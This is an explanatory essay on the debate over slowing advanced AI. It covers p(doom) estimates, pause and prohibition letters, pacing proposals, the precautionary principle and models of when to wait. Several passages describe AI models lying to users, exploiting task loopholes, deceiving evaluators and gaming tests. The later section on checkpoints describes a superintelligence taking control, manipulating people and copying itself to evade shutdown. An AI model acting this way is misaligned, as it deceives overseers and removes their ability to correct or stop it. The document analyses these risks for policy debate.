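# Alarm, dismissal and the case for slowing advanced AI at critical points

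## What alarm, dismissal and pacing mean in the debate over advanced AI

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Several companies are trying to build it. Some of their leaders and many independent scientists think it could go catastrophically wrong, while other experts find the worry far-fetched.

Alarm is the view that advanced AI poses a danger grave and near enough to demand urgent action. Dismissal is the view that the danger is unreal or remote, or that people invoke it to hide other interests. A third group, which by 2026 included the heads of some AI companies, wants development to continue but to slow down at certain dangerous points, an approach they call pacing.

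### What people fear, and why some experts doubt it

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The easiest route to picture is misuse, in which someone uses a capable system to attack computer networks or design a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites scientists who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design novel biochemical weapons instead.

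Loss of control is harder to picture, and it lies behind most talk of extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues trace the problem to how companies make AI. Instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line, engineers run an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can reliably read a goal off those numbers or write one into them, so a system can come out of training misaligned, with aims its developers never intended. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, might take control from people to stop them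 from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted, think humanity would probably survive even very bad misuse of AI, but do not think it could recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

Both fears become more pressing with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. If AI took over that part too, the speed of progress would depend on computing power rather than human researchers, and small misalignments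 could compound as each model built the next. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The doubters object to different links in this chain. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects people to see the dangers coming and have time to change course. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, contrasts his view with that of the doomsayers. Brooks's reassurance depends heavily on the speed of progress, which automated AI research would change. But the acceleration could stall. Anthropic thinks this unlikely but lists ways it might happen: good research judgment may not come from ever larger training runs, or chips and electricity may run short.

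### p(doom) and its troubles

People in the field often reduce all of this to one number, p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and the online rationalist community, and it spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

Published estimates of the probability of "doom" range from nearly zero to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the founding work in modern AI, are at 20% and 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is at 10–25%. Some of these people define "doom" as extinction and others include any permanent disempowerment of humanity, so they are not all estimating the same event.

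Levels of alarm are easier to compare when people answer the same question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Before the public event, held at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the question and got a mean of 50.5%. They had added a parenthetical about AI development going on "unimpeded", but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so the effect of the wording is unknown. Researchers have since put the survey question to 241 language models, and the result was 10%, according to *Large language models put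 existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That figure presumably reflects what people have written about the subject more than any independent insight into it.

Differences in dates and conditions confuse the debate as much as differences in definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of the chance of extinction from people who have worked inside the leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could consistently hold both Hubinger's and Irving's views, because Irving's estimate has no time limit. Williams could be fairly hopeful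 overall if he expected regulation.

As that last estimate shows, a single p(doom) can mislead because the probability depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the choices of developers and governments determine the size of the risk, and rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

### How likely, how soon, and what to do

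Alarm and dismissal each combine separate judgments about how likely the harm is, how soon it could come, and what anyone should do about it. A person can be alarmed about how likely the harm is but relaxed about how soon it could come. Another response is complacency, which means accepting that a danger exists but doing little about it.

Dismissal is the more varied of the two main postures. LeCun's doubts are about likelihood, while Brooks's are about timing and warning. Schneier and Sanders call talk of extinction "hype" that can draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased policing and hiring software (the distraction claim). They also suspect that rules favoured by the big AI companies would be costly enough to shut out start-ups, which would be regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the companies it should restrain. Neither complaint implies that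 the risk is zero, and their essay warns against dismissing the "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" out of hand. Some months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had written that present and future harms are not mutually exclusive challenges. Schneier and Sanders come close to agreeing when they write that civilisation is big enough for more than one problem.

Some of the fiercest disagreement comes from different expectations about timing, often without anyone noticing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and favours preparing to slow it, observes that opponents of pacing say they want AI to go fast, but that the "fast" they have in mind, though very quick by historical standards, is not especially fast. If that is right, much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance. Someone who expects a decade of steady improvement and someone who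 expects AI to redesign itself within two years will disagree about slowing it even if they care equally about safety.

A person's estimate does not determine which policy they support either. Bengio, at 20%, signed both a 2023 letter asking for a pause and a 2025 statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence. Amodei's range of 10–25% includes Bengio's figure, yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. Elon Musk, at 10–30%, signed the pause letter but runs an AI company. Scher and colleagues note his explanation that the race would happen regardless.

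Someone with a low p(doom) can also support a halt. Scher and colleagues point out that societies impose strict safeguards on risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%, such as those from nuclear power, where far fewer lives are at stake. By that standard, someone who puts the risk at 1%, or well below it, could favour stopping. They add that a halt would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful models, so someone who doesn't fear misaligned machines might want one too. The Future of Life Institute argued similarly in 2023, telling readers who thought human-level AI was hype "That's OK" and pointing them to the harm existing systems could do.

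*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) supports pacing from the opposite direction, that of someone who wants technology to advance quickly. Its motto is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Sorting people into optimists and "doomers" (a mostly pejorative word for several different views) would obscure nearly all of these differences.

### From the pause letter to the end of 2025

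The public argument took its current shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The proposed pause did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The organisers hoped the few companies able to train such systems would use the time to agree on safer ways to proceed, and admitted that the necessary rules would take longer than six months to write.

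More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that competition had trapped technology executives in a "race to the bottom", and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting a global conversation, and lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law and hearings in the US Congress among the events that followed. Their timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused them, since GPT-4 itself was alarming people in the same months.

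In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the major AI companies signed it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares its signatures with those on the pause letter. Apart from Musk, company leaders had not signed the pause letter, which asked for restrictions, but they signed the extinction statement, which warned of the danger without asking for any.

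Governments took up the theme in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. By February 2025, the mood had changed. France named its summit in Paris that month the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

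In a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei regretted both phases. He wrote that "doomerism", often expressed in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that the later turn to opportunity ignored real threats just as they were getting closer.

Alarm persisted in the meantime. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would not be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to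 Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. No leader of an AI company had signed by the end of that month.

### Pause, moratorium, pacing, and the means to slow down later

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of AI training or deployment, like the one proposed in the March 2023 letter. A moratorium has no fixed end, and governments lift it only if stated conditions are met. The October 2025 statement fits that definition, but its supporters disagreed on what to call it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the word "moratorium". A signatory writing in Asia Times called it a global ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

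Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who judges whether those conditions are met. The 2025 statement is incomplete by that test because it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition but doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree. Scher and colleagues propose a much more detailed agreement, led by the United States and China. Governments would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise models could keep improving below the limit. The halt could last for decades.

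Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, including being able to slow it. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defines it as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction. A short pause is one option. Another would let companies use models for AI research only if they finished training at least nine months earlier. If governments could run it well, the group would prefer a rule that limits the danger directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

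Even a limit that sounds this strict allows a large total risk over many months. Three companies running at the limit for eighteen months make 54 company-months. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, which leaves about a 42% chance of disaster. The group knows the total is this high. In its worked example, offered only as an illustration, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and the rule lowers that to around 40%.

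*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" in a milder sense. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training or technical progress halts. The essay says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that this had changed by 2026. The argument relies on the idea of a critical point, a stage at which continuing could be hard to reverse and waiting could reveal or fix a danger. A slowdown may waste time if it comes before that stage, or be too late if it comes after.

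Building the means to slow down later is a still smaller request. It covers ways to check what other laboratories are doing, legal powers, and agreements between countries, and it would not change the current pace of development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government for this in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down then. The case for the request rests on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one signatory from OpenAI who opposes stopping AI and promised to fight any permanent pause.

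### Three questions and the evidence for them

It is hard to measure how alarm and dismissal affect public opinion and policy. Experiments can isolate the effect of a message by showing different texts to comparable groups, but they mostly record what people say shortly afterwards, not how they vote or which laws pass. Surveys can track worry over years but don't show what changed it. The evidence for effects on policy is mainly the historical record, including the events of 2026, and the causes there are hard to separate, as they were after the pause letter.

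Whether a deliberate slowdown at critical points is sensible depends partly on values, so judging it takes argument as well as evidence. The argument begins with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify action before the harm is proven. Mathematical models can show when waiting is worthwhile, given assumptions about the danger and how much people learn by waiting. They cannot show whether those assumptions are correct, and surveys of experts provide only opinions about them. Earlier pauses in other sciences provide real cases, but none involved a technology that might speed up its own development.

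The remaining question is whether labels such as "doomer" make the debate worse. Studies of language can show who uses the word, about whom, and with how much contempt, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether it changes what listeners believe or their willingness to listen.

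## The argument from precaution and its critics

People who want to slow AI down at critical points tend to rely on four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do some kinds of harm that nobody could reverse.
2. Work on making AI safe lags behind work on making it more capable.
3. At certain stages, waiting would reveal whether a system is dangerous, or give people time to fix it.
4. A short delay has a limited cost.

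If all four claims are true, it seems sensible for developers to slow down at those stages. The argument also assumes that slowing down would delay the danger, which it won't if a less careful rival carries on.

### Irreversible harm and the precautionary principle

Human extinction and a permanent loss of control would both be irreversible. The dispute over the first premise is about whether either is likely enough to act on before anyone has proof. The precautionary principle is meant to answer that question, and it comes in weak and strong forms.

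The weak form of the precautionary principle is hard to object to. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this kind of statement a truism, though a useful one when an interest group demands unambiguous evidence of harm before it will accept any regulation. People already follow the principle when they buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Sunstein also thinks that a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which is one death on average, deserves extremely serious attention. The same chance of killing everyone alive would be about 80,000 deaths on average.

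Even so, the harm has to be a realistic possibility. Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, reports that this is the only point all scholars of the principle seem to agree on. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is a fantasy could reject the argument on this ground, but it is hard to be very confident in that when the median answer among surveyed AI researchers was 5%. Those researchers have no past cases to go on and could be badly wrong, but so could the optimists. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about the risk.

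The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the proponent of an activity should bear that burden, not the public. Sunstein borrows a finer classification from Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, and some AI proposals fit it quite well. Stewart's mildest version holds only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. In July 2026, AI company employees asked for the means to slow down later, and their request needs only this version. A stricter version keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, much as Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at a size that leading models passed years ago. A third requires the best available protective technology. The strictest prohibits an activity that poses an uncertain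 but potentially serious danger unless its proponents can show that the risk is negligible, and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence comes close to this.

Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle. He argues that regulating one risk usually creates or prolongs another, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every course, including doing nothing. For example, a laboratory could not release an AI system for medical research, because the system might be dangerous, or withhold it, because patients might die of diseases it would have helped to cure. In Sunstein's view, people find guidance in the principle only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains. They also judge dangers by how easily they come to mind, and a machine takeover is much easier to picture than the particular patient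 who would have lived.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a rule about who must demonstrate safety. Read that way, it does give guidance. A company that wants to train a more powerful system must research the risks and make its case before training it. But this treats not building the system as the safe default, and Sunstein argues that it may not be.

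Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, offers a narrower version that avoids much of this criticism. It applies only when three conditions hold, all taken from John Rawls's work on justice. People must lack reliable probabilities, or have good reason to doubt the ones they have. They must care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. And the risk must include an outcome they cannot accept. It is then reasonable to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

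Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly qualifies, partly because the estimated cost of stabilising emissions was only about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out that a permanent loss of that size in the United States would mean income per person doubled by 2062 instead of 2060.

Advanced AI clearly meets two of Gardiner's conditions. Extinction is unacceptable, and published estimates of its probability differ too widely for anyone to rely on them. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because people care a great deal about what advanced AI might bring. Giving it up forever would fail that condition, but building it six months later would give up only six months of benefits, rather like Schelling's two years. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short slowdown much better than it supports a permanent ban.

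Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, identify a serious weakness in the argument from precaution as applied to climate. Rawls imagined one chooser with two well-defined options, one of which had a tolerable worst outcome. Real governments are not in that position. A strict climate policy may push polluting industries into countries with laxer rules, or bring to power a government that does nothing about emissions. Similarly, if slowing AI might let a less cautious developer take the lead, the worst outcome of slowing is also a catastrophe, and maximin can no longer separate the options. People must then weigh probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

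*There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that precaution is a collection of diverse practices, such as those in navigation, that nobody can rank from weak to strong. Even if that is right, a policy on AI doesn't need a single principle. Sunstein's more practical advice for the weak form is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A slowdown with a defined trigger follows the same logic.

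### How far safety work lags

The second premise seems to describe the present accurately. Swoboda and colleagues note that large models have acquired abilities their developers did not predict, and that tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Anthropic admits that human review has become a bottleneck, which suggests the problem gets worse as AI does more of the work.

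The size of the lag is less certain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents try open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. So capability may be less far ahead than scores on checkable tasks suggest, at least in the kind of work that would let AI redesign itself.

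A lag in safety research could equally be a reason to spend more on it instead of slowing AI development, and better AI could help with the research too. But researchers can't study a model before it exists, however much funding they have. If they need six months to understand how a new kind of system fails, and its successor arrives in three, more money may not be enough.

### What waiting is worth

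Waiting can be valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists showed this in 1974 by studying decisions that can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forest around Paris, and proved that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

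A two-period example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company has a new AI system with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the system is safe, it brings benefits worth 20 this year and 80 afterwards. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes a permanent loss of 500, whenever the release happens. The company could:

- release it now, for an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40;
- wait a year, learn nothing and release it anyway, for 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = 22;
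- wait a year, find out whether it is dangerous and release it only if it is safe, for 0.9 × 80 = 72.

Waiting to find out is worth 32 more than going ahead now, because the company gives up 18 in expected benefits this year but avoids an expected loss of 50. An analyst who compared only going ahead now with never releasing the system, which is worth 0, would miss this and tell the company to go ahead. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice available without waiting, which here is 32.

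All of the gain from waiting comes from learning. If the company learns nothing, waiting is worth only 22, less than releasing the system immediately. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, makes the same point about postponing any irreversible investment. The best reply to people who want to pause as early as possible is therefore that a pause before there are systems worth studying has drawbacks and yields little knowledge, which was Amodei's complaint about slowing down in 2023.

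Waiting can be worthwhile even if testing is imperfect. If a year of testing never flagged a safe system as dangerous, waiting would beat immediate release as long as the tests caught more than 36% of dangerous systems. If the tests caught 80% of dangerous systems, waiting would still be better as long as they wrongly flagged fewer than about 30% of safe ones.

The result is more sensitive to how likely and how bad the danger is. With perfect testing, waiting is better if the chance of danger is above about 4%. If the loss is 5,000 instead of 500, that threshold falls to about 0.4%. Two people who accept the same argument could therefore disagree about waiting because one has a p(doom) of 1% and the other 10%, or because one thinks extinction would be far worse than any ordinary disaster. Similarly, the OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of keeping options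 open mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds in more situations than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

Rivals weaken the case for waiting more than any of this. Suppose a competitor might release a copy of the system during the year of waiting, so that any danger arrives anyway. The value of waiting falls from 72 by 50 times the probability of that release, and waiting stops being worthwhile once the probability passes 64%. That threshold would be lower if the competitor's version were more dangerous. So the common objection that "someone else will build it" is sometimes correct, depending on how likely the other release is and how soon it would come. A company with a two-year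 lead can wait six months, but one with a two-month lead may need an agreement with its rivals first. Whether they would keep it is a question for game theory.

### What waiting costs

In the example, a year's delay is a modest loss, but waiting also causes some irreversible losses. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and warming that has already happened cannot be undone. With AI, the main irreversible loss from waiting is the deaths of people whose illnesses a more capable system would have helped to cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off.

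How many people a delay would harm depends on what is slowing medical progress. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptical reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials still take years. If so, getting a model six months later might barely change when patients get a drug. A delay would do more harm in fields like software, where people can start using a new model almost immediately.

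The fourth premise also depends on the delay staying short. If each generation of models took six months to build and then had to wait for three, progress would run at two-thirds of its former speed for as long as the rule lasted, and the losses from delay would grow every year. Those losses may be worth accepting, but they would be larger than the losses from one short delay.

### Three places to slow down

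To turn "slow down at critical points" into a policy, somebody has to decide which points count. The table gives one plausible version of each of the three obvious candidates.

| Critical point | What would trigger the slowdown | What people would do with the time | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI research is fully automated | AI systems can run a research project from choosing the question to judging the result | Check the systems for hidden aims, build tools to supervise research that people can't review by hand, agree on inspections with rivals | Outside evaluators confirm that people can still catch and correct bad work |
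| After a capability exists but before wide release | Tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended networks | Add safeguards, and give defenders early access so that they can repair weak points | Outside testers fail to get round the safeguards, and defenders finish the urgent repairs |
| After a failed test or a serious incident | A model deceives its evaluators, or an AI system does major harm in the real world | Find the cause, look for the same fault in other models, repair and retest | Investigators can explain the failure, and the repaired system passes unfamiliar tests |

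In principle, the most useful time to slow down is before AI research is fully automated, while people still do enough of the work to notice mistakes and before any sudden acceleration. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one is an example. But it is hard to define what should trigger the slowdown. Automation is likely to come gradually, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that most attempts to measure progress towards it rely on tasks whose results are easy to check. A slowdown triggered by performance on those tasks could start years early, while one that waited for AI to produce research that experts accept might start after the acceleration had begun.

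Another problem is that if a pause stops large training runs but not chip production or research, the means to build a much stronger system will accumulate in the meantime. When the pause ends, a company could make several generations of progress in one jump, and nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between. This is a good objection to a pause that stops only large training runs and then lifts the limit all at once. It has less force if developers raise the limit in steps and test at each one. The limits on algorithm research that Scher and colleagues propose would also shrink the jump, but they would make the policy slower and more intrusive.

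Waiting between building a model and releasing it widely is easier. Because the model already exists, testers can examine it and defenders can prepare for a specific threat. The delay helps most with misuse. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the company can keep using the model internally, and a misaligned model may first cause harm there.

A delay can also concentrate power, because while it lasts one company, and perhaps one government, has a capability that everyone else lacks. If that capability is breaking into computer networks, a few months of exclusive access is a large advantage. Giving a wide range of defenders early access would reduce the problem, as would having outsiders record how the company itself uses the model, though neither would remove it entirely. Racing ahead could also concentrate power, since the winner might gain a lead that nobody else could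 close, so the objection applies more to a badly designed delay than to delay itself.

A slowdown after a failed test or an incident has the best evidence behind it and would probably be the easiest to justify to the public. But the first serious incident might be irreversible. Failed tests are better triggers because they come earlier than incidents, but a company that has to stop whenever a model fails has a reason to choose easy tests, or to train the model until it passes without fixing the underlying fault. Outside evaluators and unfamiliar tests are meant to counter this.

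A sensible policy might use all of these candidates, with a stronger response where the evidence is stronger. Each slowdown could also have a maximum length, so that extending it would require a new decision. That would help keep the fourth premise true.

### Will there be chances to step in later?

Some people accept most of this and still see no need to prepare. They think a dangerous AI would have to get past so many human decisions that somebody would stop it. Swoboda and colleagues, a group of mostly philosophers that includes a Future of Life Institute staff member, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and describe several versions of it.

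The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and co-authors argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and would want to preserve them much as people want to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They add that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to reconsider before then. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from misuse.

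Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence. They argue that such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks instead of waiting for access, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply follows largely from the definition of superintelligence, since a system that far exceeds people in nearly every field will also exceed them at avoiding shutdown. It is less informative about dangerous systems that fall well short of superintelligence, for which the off switch may work perfectly well.

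The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence looks more promising to them, but they doubt that people would recognise they had reached it or cooperate in stopping. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no laboratory joined the 2023 pause, when far less money was at stake. One failed request is fairly thin evidence, since many people at the time thought the models too weak to justify stopping, but it does show that having an opportunity to stop isn't enough.

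The argument therefore gives little support to dismissal. It concludes that humans *can* prevent disaster by making the right decisions at the right moments. Making those decisions requires tests that can detect the danger, someone with the authority to halt the work, and a way to know whether rivals have halted too. People who want to prepare for a slowdown are asking for these same things, and anyone who is relaxed about AI because there will be checkpoints should want them too.

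### An indefinite ban, or stronger institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a conditional slowdown is far too little. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They want governments to ban its development worldwide, with no end date, and to be willing to destroy a data centre that violates the ban.

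Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with supporters of pacing mainly about the third premise. They hold that tests on weaker systems can't show how a system will behave once it is strong enough to take over, and that nobody gets a second attempt if the first one goes wrong. In terms of the invented example, they think the tests catch almost nothing and the chance of danger is very high. At a 95% chance of danger, releasing the system has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 500 = −470. Waiting a year without learning anything is slightly worse, at −471, and never releasing it is best, at 0.

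A ban follows naturally from their beliefs, but the evidence doesn't support anything like their confidence in them. They might be right that tests on weaker models will miss the failure that matters most, but researchers can partly check this as they go by seeing how well tests on one generation predict the behaviour of the next. If the predictions kept failing, that would be a strong reason to turn a temporary slowdown into a moratorium.

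A ban would also be more dangerous to get wrong. It would have to cover every country capable of large training runs, for decades if necessary, and whoever policed the world's data centres would hold great power. Enforcing it by force could start a war. A short slowdown carries smaller versions of these risks, and people can abandon it if it isn't working. But a system of inspection takes years to build, so those who want a conditional slowdown would have to start on some of the hard parts of a ban before they are sure they need one.

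Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan object from the other side. Their chart of the debate has one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. More surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics do too, and they therefore see slowing the growth of AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite corner of the chart want to protect existing professions and rules from disruption, even where the technology is better, as with self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

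The "missing quadrant" of their title scores high on both. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society profoundly, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues now want serious reform of institutions and a broad range of defences, centred on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping them aligned or out of the wrong hands.

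Resilience can sometimes take the place of waiting. If better defences cut the loss in the invented example from 500 to 150, releasing the system at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75, slightly more than the 72 from waiting. Such a reduction seems realistic for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, because patched software and good vaccines limit the damage. It is much harder to see what resilience would mean against a superintelligence that had already taken control. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people like Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether that could ever happen.

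These critics are less opposed to pacing than they might seem. They grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. A society could use a slowdown to build better defences. But an institution that needs ten years to reform could do little in a few months, so the reforms would have to begin long before anyone reached a critical point.

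## Mathematical models of when to wait

How long it is worth waiting depends on how quickly the danger shrinks, what people lose in the meantime and what rivals do. Several economists and philosophers have built models that calculate an answer from assumptions about these things. The most detailed is Nick Bostrom's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He concludes that developers should usually move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

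### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two choices. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. He assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

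(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would end ageing therefore has little reason to accept the 97% limit.

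Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so never launching isn't safe either. This is a good point against treating the present as free of risk. But launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who haven't agreed to it, whereas a surgeon operates on one consenting patient.

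### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. The risk would be lower, but some people who might have benefited would have died by then.

A simplified version of Bostrom's model, which ignores the value of life before the launch, shows how the two effects balance. Suppose the risk of catastrophe after t years of waiting is r = r₀·e^(−kt), where r₀ is the risk today and k is the speed at which safety research reduces it. Suppose also that people die of ordinary causes at a rate m. A person benefits only by living until the launch and then surviving it, and the probability of that is e^(−mt)(1 − r). Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a good launch in proportion to kr, but costs m(1 − r) because some people die first. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

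r/(1 − r) = m/k.

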